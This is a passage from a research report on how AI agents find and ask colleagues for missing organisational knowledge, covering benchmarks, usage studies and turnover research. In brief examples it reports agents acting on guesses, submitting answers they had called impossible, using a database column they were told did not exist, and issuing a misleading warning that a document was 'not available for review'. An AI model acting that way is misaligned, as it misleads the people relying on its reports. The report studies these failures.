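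Hsu and Lu ran each task three times with each of four OpenAI models. A run succeeded if the shop's database ended up as it should and, for some tasks, a language model also approved the conversation. On average, the agents succeeded in 83% of runs with direct access, 74% with Vega and 45% with the six specialists. Moving from Vega to the six specialists affected some models much more than others.

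| Model | One known intermediary | Six undeclared specialists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 65% |

The four models look almost equally good with Vega, but the older two fell far behind when they had to find their way around a group of people. The newer two dropped by 11 percentage points, which could be chance because there were only 18 tasks. The trend suggests that models released since then might lose even less, but all four tested models came from one company.

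The search was also expensive. With the specialists, an agent took 26.2 actions and cost $1.06 per run, compared with 13 to 14 actions and $0.25 to $0.47 in the other arrangements. On average, between five and seven questions per run went to somebody who couldn't answer them. GPT-5.2 took the most actions, 33.2, and had the least success.

### Finding the person and getting the answer

The agents failed in 118 of the 216 runs with the specialists. Hsu and Lu used the logs to work out how far each of these runs had got.

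| Where the run stopped | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never approached anyone who held a missing fact | 12 |
| It approached such a person, but the information was still missing at the end | 72 |
| It had all the information but never tried to act on it | 10 |
| It acted, but did something wrong or left something out | 19 |
| It took the right actions, but the run still failed | 5 |

The agents usually found the right people. Every model contacted at least 62% of the specialists a task required. But GPT-5.2 got only 27% of them to do what was needed, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 75%. Similarly, Lewis found that the groups whose members had changed struggled more with passing on knowledge than with knowing who had it.

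The logs don't show whether the agent or the specialist was at fault. The agent may have asked too vaguely or left out a number the specialist needed, or the specialist may have given a poor answer or refused a reasonable request. The specialists were also language models, running on GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off. Hsu and Lu didn't have people check the specialists' replies, so they don't blame the agents for the 72 runs.

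### How much referral explains

An agent that asked around succeeded in 95% of Zuin's simulations and in 45% of Incognita's runs with specialists. Referrals may explain the difference. In Zuin's companies, an employee who knew nothing about the table could still name somebody who did, whereas in Incognita, an agent that asked the wrong specialist learned only that it should try one of the others. A referral after each misdirected question could have saved the agent several messages in every run and might have made it less likely to give up.

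The failures suggest that referral would solve only part of the problem, because in most of them the agent had already reached someone with information it needed. But the group of 72 includes every run in which the agent approached the holder of even one missing fact, so in some of these runs it may also have needed to be referred to someone else.

The two tests also differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

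| | Zuin and colleagues | Hsu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows about the staff | The formal hierarchy | Six names |
| Who has the information | Often several people | Usually one specialist |
| What staff do with a question they can't answer | May suggest a colleague | Refuse it |
| What the agent must achieve | A description that mentions every column | A correct change to a database |
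| Models playing the agent | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol |

The lower score in Incognita may come partly from its stricter test. An agent needs the exact order number to cancel an order, whereas a description can mention every column and still be vague.

The comparison within Incognita does not isolate the effect of referral either. When Hsu and Lu replaced Vega with six specialists, they banned referral, but they also changed the number of people to contact, how specialised those people were and how many language models took part. They also stopped telling the agent who did what, and introduced refusals. As a next step, they suggest telling the agent what each specialist does, which would measure the value of a directory, much as Moreland and Myaskovsky's written information did. Measuring the value of referral would require running the same tasks with and without the ban.

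Real colleagues would probably be more helpful than Incognita's specialists and less predictable than Zuin's employees. They refer people to each other, but they may recommend a friend, the person they always recommend, or someone who has forgotten the matter. They also understand why someone is asking, so a member of the current payments team who hears that an agent wants to raise the retry limit might remember "that trouble with the bank", even if the agent asked only who owns the setting.

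The payment agent can easily combine these methods. It can find the engineer's name in the code history and ask that person directly about the exact change it has in mind. If the engineer doesn't know or doesn't reply, it can ask the current team which people dealt with payment failures at the time. Whenever someone can't answer, the agent should ask them who else might know, because a directory or a list of past changes may not show this.

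## Whether agents notice what they are missing and ask

The mathematical model of when to search and when to ask assumed that an agent knows what information it lacks. The payment agent doesn't know that it lacks anything, so nothing prompts it to ask about the retry limit.

Even when the right person is available, an agent can fail to get the answer in three ways:

- It doesn't notice the gap. The payment agent raises the limit without wondering why it is two.
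- It notices the gap and guesses. The agent wonders about the limit, decides that it probably saves processing fees, and raises it.
- It asks a useless question. The agent asks the engineer "May I improve the retry logic?" and the engineer, who has no idea what it is planning, says yes.

### Tasks with missing information

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, built *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* to find out whether agents ask when they need to. Half of its 300 tasks require a change to a software project, and half require a database query. The researchers chose tasks that strong models could mostly solve from two existing benchmarks. Annotators then created three to five gaps, which the researchers call blockers, in each task.

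| Type of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A query must cover "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which these are |
| Contradictory information | 22% | A request is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south |

The answers were in a separate list that the agent couldn't read, and annotators had to make sure the agent couldn't guess them or find them elsewhere. The agent had a tool for asking a person questions, but a language model played the person. This model compared each question with the list and returned the stored answer if the question targeted one of the blockers. Otherwise it replied only "irrelevant question".

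An agent can't see most blockers until it has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not look at the database, its questions resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could also look at the database. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to ask all its questions at the start.

### Ask-F1

An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything, which would waste people's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of the blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

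Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the payment agent's task has three blockers: why the limit is two, whether payments from cancelled cards count as failures, and how long to wait between attempts. The agent asks four questions, which are about the limit, cancelled cards, file names and code style. The first two address blockers, so its precision is 2/4 = 0.50 and its recall is 2/3 = 0.67, which gives an Ask-F1 of 0.57. An agent that needed 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers would have a recall of 0.80 but a precision of 0.08, so its Ask-F1 would be about 0.15.

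The measure counts all blockers equally. In this example, failing to ask about the wait between attempts would lower the score as much as failing to ask about the limit, although the second failure could freeze customers' accounts.

### Scores with and without the option to ask

Trinh and colleagues first tested four models. The pass rates in the table are the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

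| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed with the option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
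| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The models almost always failed when they could not ask, because the researchers had accepted only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time in that condition.

The pass rates understate how well the agents asked, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every blocker. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each blocker would resolve all four in a task only 14% of the time.

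Agents resolved fewer blockers in software tasks than in database tasks, except for the two older GPT models, which did slightly better in software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in software tasks from their extensive knowledge of common programming practice. Database tasks depend more on an organisation's own definitions, such as what makes a school "overcrowded", and it is easier to notice when these are missing. If this is right, the retry limit is a difficult case because it looks like an ordinary programming matter.

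### Overlooking, guessing and asking badly

Low recall alone doesn't show whether an agent overlooked a gap or noticed it and guessed. To find out more, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures from the agents' logs.

GPT-5.3 Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although the average task had four blockers. Most of its failures came from acting confidently on a wrong belief, which suggests that it seldom noticed it was missing information.

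Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing what it was missing. In some runs it wrote that a task was impossible as stated, but still submitted an answer. GPT-5.4 once even used a column called "economic_resilience" in its query to represent "stable economic conditions", although it had been told in the information supplied with the task that the database had no such column.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, and only about a third of them targeted a blocker. The simulated person answered vague questions with "irrelevant question", where a real colleague might ask what the agent meant. A useless question may therefore harm the task less in a real company, though it still interrupts someone.

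Models have improved greatly since then. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33 on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, compared with 9.67 for GPT-5.4. These appear to be pass rates when agents can ask questions. Some older models score higher than in the original paper (Claude Opus 4.6 has risen from 24 to 38.33), so changes to the test may explain part of the increase. But a model still has to resolve every blocker to pass, so the best agents now seem to find most gaps of this kind.

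### Colleagues who have the missing documents

In HiL-Bench, the agent is told in its instructions that a knowledgeable person is available, but an agent in a company may have to realise by itself that a particular colleague could help. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which several agents worked together. Each agent had private documents and tools, and could look up the others in a directory and message them.

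In 224 of the 488 scenarios, a lead agent had to prepare a legal document while other agents held some of the sources. The researchers varied whether the task named the colleague who had each missing document, and this mattered far more than the directory did. Lead agents often contacted nobody when the task didn't mention what their colleagues held, and naming the documents prompted them to ask.

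In 46 runs, a lead agent using OpenAI's Codex sent no messages and never mentioned the colleagues in the directory. One of these agents was drafting a fee letter for a loan. It noticed that the commitment letter and other documents were missing, decided to work from the two documents it had, and warned the reader about the gap. The communications analyst had the commitment letter and would have received a request for it immediately.

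Other lead agents considered their colleagues but dismissed them. One, a Claude agent writing a notice to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, described its colleagues as "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable".

The agent drafting the fee letter noticed the gap and didn't invent what was missing. But its warning that the letter was "not available for review" was misleading, because a manager who read it would probably assume that somebody had looked for the letter.

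The scores for the finished work barely reflected such failures. One of two agents wrote a report on whether a property complied with zoning rules without ever seeing the text of the rules, which the other agent had. The report still scored 0.91 out of 1. A company that judges its agents by how complete their documents look may not discover that they don't ask for information they lack.

### What a successful request looked like

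In one scenario, the assignment referred to eight attached documents, but the lead agent found only four and wasn't told who had the rest. It listed those four and asked the communications analyst whether they had the others or any messages identifying them. The agent knew from the count that documents were missing, and its question made clear to the colleague exactly what it needed.

Another lead agent asked a less useful question. It gave a technical specialist the background to a confidential memo from Brussels and asked for help with it, but the specialist couldn't see the memo and had only a different document. Shekkizhar et al. found several similar requests, in which an agent asked a colleague to analyse the agent's own material instead of finding out what the colleague had.

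Asking the right colleague a good question could also fail. Lead agents often submitted their work before a colleague had replied, especially in larger teams. In a task about recent news, the only analyst with web access told the lead agent that it had no access, because its usual browsing tool was blocked and it hadn't tried another way. No agent in any run went back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim. Similarly, most failures in Incognita came after the agent had reached somebody with information it needed.

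Shekkizhar et al. say their findings show which failures occur, not how common they are. The colleagues in their study were also AI agents. A human analyst who heard that somebody was drafting the fee letter might have offered the commitment letter without being asked.

### Human groups have a similar problem

People can't be relied on to volunteer what only they know, either. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose between three candidates for student president. One candidate was the best when judged on all the information, and most groups chose him when every member had read all of it.

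Stasser and Titus gave other groups the same information but divided it up, so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. Most members initially preferred someone else. Together, the members of each group had all the facts they needed to correct this, but few groups chose the best candidate after their discussion. Stasser and Titus concluded that discussions tend to bring out information that members already share and information that supports their existing preferences.

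Facts that more people know are more likely to come up, by chance alone. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, whereas a fact that only one knows, such as the reason for the retry limit, will come up 30% of the time.

The students talked to each other, while many of the lead agents never started a conversation. But both had little idea of what the others knew, and the agents did better when the task included this information. This supports giving agents a directory of what each person knows or has dealt with, and putting the relevant part in the agents' instructions, because agents may not think to open the directory.

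### How often agents stop to ask

Studies of everyday use show how often agents ask, though most of the data is about programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. It found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

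| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
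| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply something it lacked or correct something it had got wrong. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user), and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approval more often, so they may have been watching for mistakes instead of checking each step.

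In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that agents asked less often. They collected nearly 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. People also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

The two studies therefore disagree about whether the agent asks more often than people interrupt. They cover different users and periods, and may define a question differently. Baumann and colleagues also studied public projects, where the code may contain more of the relevant information than it would in a company's private system.

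These rates don't show whether the agent asked when it should have. Asking in 3% of turns would be enough if the other 97% contained everything the agent needed. Complaints from users are better evidence. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to what an agent had done. Some of their data came from an earlier version of SWE-chat.

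The agent misread what the programmer wanted in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those, the request had left out something important. So in about 12% of all the episodes, an agent filled a gap with a plausible but wrong guess. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, when the programmer wanted separate pages. The study could count only guesses that somebody noticed. If the payment agent raised the limit and the manager was pleased, the log would contain no objection to count.

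Agents also ask when they shouldn't. Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept asking for confirmation after programmers had told them not to. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of one project to make a program run faster, the agent asked the person in charge 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included the option of accepting the current result or stopping. The largest improvements came after the person questioned a limit the agent had claimed or directed it to another part of the system, and none came after a message that supplied missing information.

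How people divide work with agents may add to the problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that in a typical Claude Code session, people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while the agent makes about 80% of those about how to do it. If a manager asks an agent to reduce failed payments, raising the limit to three is a decision about how to do it, so the manager might never see that decision unless the agent asks.

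### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training can make agents better at asking questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks of one type at a time. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it gained up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found.

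On 30 new tasks of each type, the trained model asked more relevant questions, found more blockers and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. This suggests the model learned something general about recognising gaps. But every task had at least three blockers, so it may partly have learned to expect them. The test doesn't show whether it would avoid asking questions when nothing was missing.

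*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks, first with their normal settings and then with stronger instructions and an extra tool for asking questions.

| Agent and model | Passed with normal settings | Passed with the best additions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 7% | 53% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 15% |

Codex's average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 when the researchers told it that it must ask and would fail otherwise. This instruction hardly affected Claude Code, which improved more when they removed a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer. Removing the clause was aimed at guessing, because the agent could no longer use a pattern in the code in place of an answer.

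Both agents still did much worse than they would have with full information, and Trinh, Luu and colleagues found that recognising when to ask was a bigger problem than wording the question. This was partly due to the normal settings, because some of the products discourage or prevent questions once the agent has begun to make changes. A company should check for such limits before it concludes that a model is unable to ask. It should also test stronger instructions to ask on tasks with nothing missing, because an agent that must always ask would interrupt staff for no reason.

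Telling agents what each colleague knows is the only one of these remedies that researchers tested to see if it helps them find the right colleague. It worked in simulated legal teams, but it requires someone to know in advance who knows what.

None of these tests covers a gap like the one in the payment example. HiL-Bench requires each blocker to prevent the agent from completing the task correctly, and excludes values that an experienced programmer could guess, giving "3 retries" as an example. At the payment company, guessing three retries freezes customers' accounts, and an agent could make that guess without coming across an undefined word, a contradiction or a missing file.

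The company could instead require agents to find a recorded reason, or ask for one, before they change any limit that affects customers or partners. The agent would then ask about the retry limit even if nothing about it seemed unusual. Agents would also ask about many limits that nobody remembers setting, so the company would have to decide which limits are important enough to justify the interruptions.

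## What is lost when staff leave or stop asking each other

An agent that asks the right question still needs somebody who can answer it. At the payment company, the one engineer who can explain the retry limit may forget the reason for it or leave. How long such knowledge stays available to an agent depends on how often staff leave and how much their colleagues can recover afterwards.

### How much departures hurt

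Departures seem to do less damage where work follows set procedures. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Rao and Argote replaced members of some groups but not others, and gave some groups a clearer structure of roles and procedures. Losing members hurt the less structured groups more.

Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, found a similar pattern in 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, higher staff turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but mainly in stores where managers did not insist on standard procedures. The study was observational, so bad management may have caused both the turnover and the lower profits in some stores.

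A procedure preserves part of what earlier staff learned, and newcomers can follow it without knowing where it came from. For example, as long as nobody changes the retry limit, accounts won't freeze, even if everyone who knew the reason for the limit has left. The company will notice that it has lost the reason only when a person or an agent wants to change the limit.

A group may also carry on as if nobody had left. In the 2007 experiment by Lewis and others, groups that had replaced one member kept relying on the original members' division of knowledge, and performed worse as a result. They did better if the remaining members first thought about what they collectively knew. The payment company would make the same mistake if it sent every question about the bank to the engineer's replacement, who may never have dealt with the bank. A directory could lead agents to do the same if it only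 put the new name next to "payments".

People who stay also lose knowledge when they get out of practice. Brachet and David used data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate this loss from the loss caused by people leaving. Both effects were sizeable, but the effect of turnover was twice as large.

When staff leave, an organisation also loses their know-who, or knowledge of who knows what. *Strategies for Preventing a Knowledge-Loss Crisis* (Parise, Cross and Davenport, 2006) describes how Delta Air Lines suffered delays, cancellations and higher costs after losing experienced staff. When 11,000 employees were leaving after the attacks of September 2001, Delta tried to keep not only its best performers but also people in jobs with few backups, people whom others turned to in a crisis, and people with many relationships inside and outside the company.

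### Counting abandoned files

Software researchers estimate lost knowledge from the record of changes to the code. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. It assumed that only the last person to change a line of code understands it. It counted a file as abandoned when people who had left the project were the last to change at least 90% of its lines.

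They then counted the files that became abandoned in each quarter and borrowed two measures that investors use to estimate how bad an unusually bad period could be. One is the loss that a project exceeds in only 5% of quarters, and the other is the average loss in those quarters. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, and seven other open-source projects. The table shows the results for Avaya and four of these eight projects.

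| Project | Median quarter | Average quarter | Exceeded in 5% of quarters | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya | 130 | 209 | 642 | 797 |
| Chromium | 194 | 268 | 682 | 700 |
| Linux | 233 | 297 | 577 | 1,218 |
| Kodi, a media player | 76 | 134 | 397 | 1,069 |
| Apereo CAS, a login system | 0 | 9 | 41 | 103 |

Losses from staff leaving vary widely from quarter to quarter. Apereo CAS lost nothing in a typical quarter, but in its worst quarters it lost about 11 times its average. A company that plans for average turnover may be unprepared when several people leave together. The figures for the worst quarters are rough. Avaya supplied only eight quarters of data, so researchers had to extrapolate to estimate the losses expected in one quarter out of twenty.

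Both teams also simulated what would have happened if the same number of developers, chosen at random, had left. The simulated losses were mostly larger than the real ones, possibly because the people most involved in a project are less likely to leave it.

In seven of the eight open-source projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. This is not always a problem, since a file that works may not need changing. But it means an agent working on an old system will often come across code whose last author is no longer there to ask.

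### The truck factor of the payment system

A related measure is the truck factor, the number of people who would have to leave (or, in the original joke, be hit by a truck) before a project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it in two stages. First they score how well each developer is likely to know each file:

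score = 3.293 + 1.098*F* + 0.164*D* − 0.321 ln(1 + *A*)

*F* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *D* is the number of changes the developer made to it, and *A* is the number of changes everyone else made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

The second stage removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files still have an author. Suppose the payment system has ten files. Ana is an author of five, the engineer who lowered the limit is an author of three, Carla of two and David of one. Ana and the engineer are both authors of one file.

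| Who has left | Files that still have an author |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| Ana | 6 |
| Ana and the engineer | 3 |

The truck factor is 2, because the second departure leaves fewer than half of the files with an author.

Suppose the retry limit is in a 50-line file that Ana created and changed ten times. The engineer changed it once, to replace a three with a two. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.64 − 0.22 = 5.81, and the engineer's is 3.293 + 0.164 − 0.77 = 2.69, so only Ana counts as an author. If the engineer leaves, the file still has an author and only 2% of its lines are abandoned, but nobody left knows the reason for the limit. If Ana leaves instead, 98% of the lines are abandoned, even though the engineer, the only person who knows about the bank, is still there.

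These measures can help a company decide which parts of its software to ask about first, but they can't identify any of the important reasons behind it. The results also depend on what is counted as part of the project. Homebrew, a program for installing other software, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out.

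A study of 133 popular software projects found that 65% had a truck factor of 1 or 2, meaning that the loss of one or two developers would put the project in serious trouble. When developers from 67 of the projects were surveyed, 84% of the valid answers at least partly agreed with the study about who the main authors were, but only 53% at least partly accepted the truck factor. Some people understand code they have never changed, for example because they review it. Wilson (2021), who reviewed the work of Rigby and colleagues, has doubts about using file changes to measure knowledge but knows of no better measure.

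### Colleagues who moved and colleagues who forgot

Robillard (2021), in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies and collected 41 situations in which a team lost knowledge because somebody left.

A transfer within the company could be as damaging as a resignation. Developers who had moved were busy with other work and took weeks to reply, or had forgotten the answer. One architect said if you asked a developer about a feature from ten years ago, they would answer "what are you talking about?" At another company, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours a month. The developers stayed, but forgot things they had used every day and never written down.

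This is worrying for the payment company, where the engineer moved a year ago. An agent may find the engineer's name in the code history, ask a precise question, and still get no answer because the engineer no longer remembers.

Records often failed as a substitute for asking a colleague. Some staff had to ask an expert where the documentation was. Others gave up on hour-long recordings when they needed only one detail. In one case, the company deleted a leaver's files, including the recordings made for the handover.

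A more successful handover focused on real work. Before one developer left, a company executive asked for a list of past code changes that contained the relevant parts, and the developer explained them step by step. The team then used those changes as a model. Like a critical decision interview, the handover gave the expert specific cases to talk about.

Robillard found his interviewees through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common these situations are. Only nine of the 27 answered a follow-up survey, and eight of them agreed that his description of how knowledge gets lost matched their experience.

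### When to ask

Each way of getting at staff knowledge stops working at a different time. Records can outlast everyone who made them, but they become harder to interpret. Some of Robillard's interviewees could tell from the code what a program did but not whether its designers had intended it, so they didn't know whether a customer's complaint was justified. An agent that reads the same code has the same difficulty.

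Interviews have to happen while the person is available and still remembers, so an exit interview is often too late. One interviewee found two weeks' notice too short to hand over a new feature that only the leaver understood. Those two weeks would also have to cover years of other work, and neither side knows which details somebody will need later. It would have been better to interview the payment engineer soon after the bank froze the accounts, or at the latest before the engineer moved to the other team.

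Asking a colleague when the need arises works only while that person stays, remembers and replies. A few former employees still help. One retired developer left his contact details and offered to write down what his successors should know, now that he had the time. But some staff were reluctant to contact people who had left, and a company can't let an agent send confidential questions to someone who no longer works there.

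So a company that relies on its agents to ask staff questions should find out which subjects only one person understands, and interview those people first. It can leave the other subjects until somebody needs them, because more than one person could still answer.

### Successors and the benefits of turnover

Departures don't always do harm. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* notes that past research found no consistent link between overall turnover and performance. It suggests the effect depends on how skilled the leavers, remaining staff and newcomers are, which positions people leave, and whether they leave all at once or over time.

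Some turnover may even help. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), which used data from 30 divisions of one public agency, found that performance on tasks with many set rules was best at a moderate level of turnover. *Membership Matters* (Arrow and McGrath, 1993), a study of 22 small groups, found that groups with a temporary guest or absent members did better at reflecting on how they worked together, though not at other tasks. A newcomer may prompt people to explain things they usually take for granted.

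Successors also rebuild much of what a team has lost. At Avaya, 81% of the developers who took over abandoned files had at least a year's experience. On Chrome the figure was 54%, and newcomers in their first three months took over only 16% of the files. Rigby and colleagues used the history of changes to predict the successor correctly 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% on Chrome. An agent could use the same method to find the next best person to ask.

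Two studies looked at open-source projects that lost all of the developers counted in their truck factor. Both counted a project as surviving if it attracted at least one new key developer.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 very popular ones | 36,464, many of them small |
| Lost all their key developers | 16% | 90% |
| Survived, out of those | 41% | 27% |

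The figures in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) and *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) differ partly because small projects often depend on one person. The papers also seem to use different definitions. Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone only if the project continued for at least a year without them, while Nourry and colleagues apparently also counted projects in which all work had stopped, some of which were probably finished rather than abandoned.

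In most of the projects that survived, one new developer was enough. Avelino and colleagues asked 33 such developers what had made the job difficult, and the main obstacles were a lack of time and trouble getting permission to change the code. Missing knowledge was not a main obstacle, but the survey couldn't include people who had tried to take over a project and failed.

However, rebuilding takes effort. One of Robillard's interviewees worked three or four long days to understand where a problem was. Code also shows what a program does more clearly than why it does it. At the payment company, a successor could study the system for months without discovering the bank's rule. The successor could phone the bank to learn it, but would first need a reason to call. Otherwise, the company might not learn of the rule until it had frozen its customers' accounts again.

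### Code that no colleague wrote

All of these measures depend on people understanding the code they submit, and AI agents make this less likely. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. It points out that companies designed their checks for human authors, whom colleagues can question later. Once an agent's session ends, there is no author left to ask about the code.

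Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that the truck factor and similar measures have become meaningless. When an agent writes code and a person accepts it, the history may name that person as the author. The history looks the same whether they studied the code carefully, glanced at it or didn't read it at all. Wheeler concludes that no adjustment to the formula can help, because the history doesn't contain the necessary information.

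This probably goes too far. A record that fits several levels of understanding can still be useful if some are more likely than others. Somebody who accepted a change last week will usually know more about it than somebody who has never seen it, though how much more is an open question. Wheeler presents no new data but makes a testable prediction that developers who poorly understand a system with a healthy truck factor will have trouble resolving incidents, and that the truck factor won't predict this trouble.

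Testing this would require measuring understanding directly. Wheeler suggests checking whether developers can predict how a system will behave, find where to make a given change, and reconstruct the reason for a decision. A team could check the last of these informally by asking who can explain its ten riskiest settings.

The problem also affects an agent looking for someone to ask. The rule of thumb that the last person to change a line probably remembers it best comes from a time when people wrote their own code. If an agent had lowered the retry limit and an engineer had approved the change in a few seconds, the history would lead to someone who had never heard of the bank's rule.

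### Questions that now go to AI

Knowledge can also become harder to find when staff stay but talk to each other less. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It reports that people had begun to ask Claude first when they had questions they used to ask colleagues. Some interviewees had fewer opportunities for mentoring and working together. One said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often."

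This finding comes from interviews, not a count of questions, so it doesn't show how large the change was. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* gives some indirect support, because 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code, which is a common reason to ask a colleague. But some of them may previously have read the code by themselves or left the question unanswered. Many of the survey's other figures are also respondents' own estimates, such as the share of their work they could fully delegate, which they gave in bands of 20 percentage points.

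A later account suggests that the change continued. *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Fiona Fung, who leads the teams behind two of Anthropic's agent products, as saying that work had begun to feel lonely because everyone was mostly working with their agents. The company introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches, and Fung considers both successful. This is one manager's impression, and people who build AI agents probably use them more than almost anyone else.

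None of these studies measured whether employees now know less about who knows what. There is some reason to think they do, because newcomers learn what their colleagues know partly by asking them questions, and the colleagues learn about the newcomers in turn. If a new employee asks an AI system instead, the answer may be equally good, but neither the employee nor their colleagues learn what the others know.

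If that happens often, several of the methods described earlier should work less well. An agent that asks "who else might know?" depends on staff who can name someone. Facts would also spread less between colleagues, so more of them would be known to only one person, and the organisation would lose more knowledge with each departure. The simulations by Zuin and colleagues are consistent with this, since the agent had to search for longer when employees had no informal friendships. But applying any of this to real companies whose staff use AI is conjecture.

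There are also reasons to expect the opposite. People may ask an AI system questions they would be too embarrassed to ask a colleague. If it answers the routine ones, experts may have more time for the difficult ones. Conversations with an AI system also leave a written record, unlike a chat in a corridor.

The loss would be most serious when the AI system answers questions it doesn't have the knowledge to answer. One of Anthropic's engineers described a "cold start problem", in which Claude lacks by default much of what the engineer knows about how the team's code works. A newcomer who gets a plausible but wrong reason for the retry limit may never speak to the engineer who knows the real one. Companies can reduce this risk if their AI systems name the person each piece of internal knowledge came from, as Hivemind does, and suggest whom to ask when they find no recorded reason. The newcomer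 would then learn, without first asking a colleague, that the engineer knows about the bank.

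## Whether staff will share what they know with agents

Even if the payment engineer remembers the bank and an agent asks the right question, the engineer has to be willing to answer. Interviews depend on the same willingness, and so do the records to some extent, because staff may write less if they worry about how their employer will use what they write.

### Releasing a skill to AI or to colleagues

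Song and colleagues tested whether people are less willing to share what they know with AI systems than with other people. They recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing. Each did a simulated task from their own line of work. Salespeople, for instance, negotiated a renewal with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they had authority to approve. The experiment went like this:

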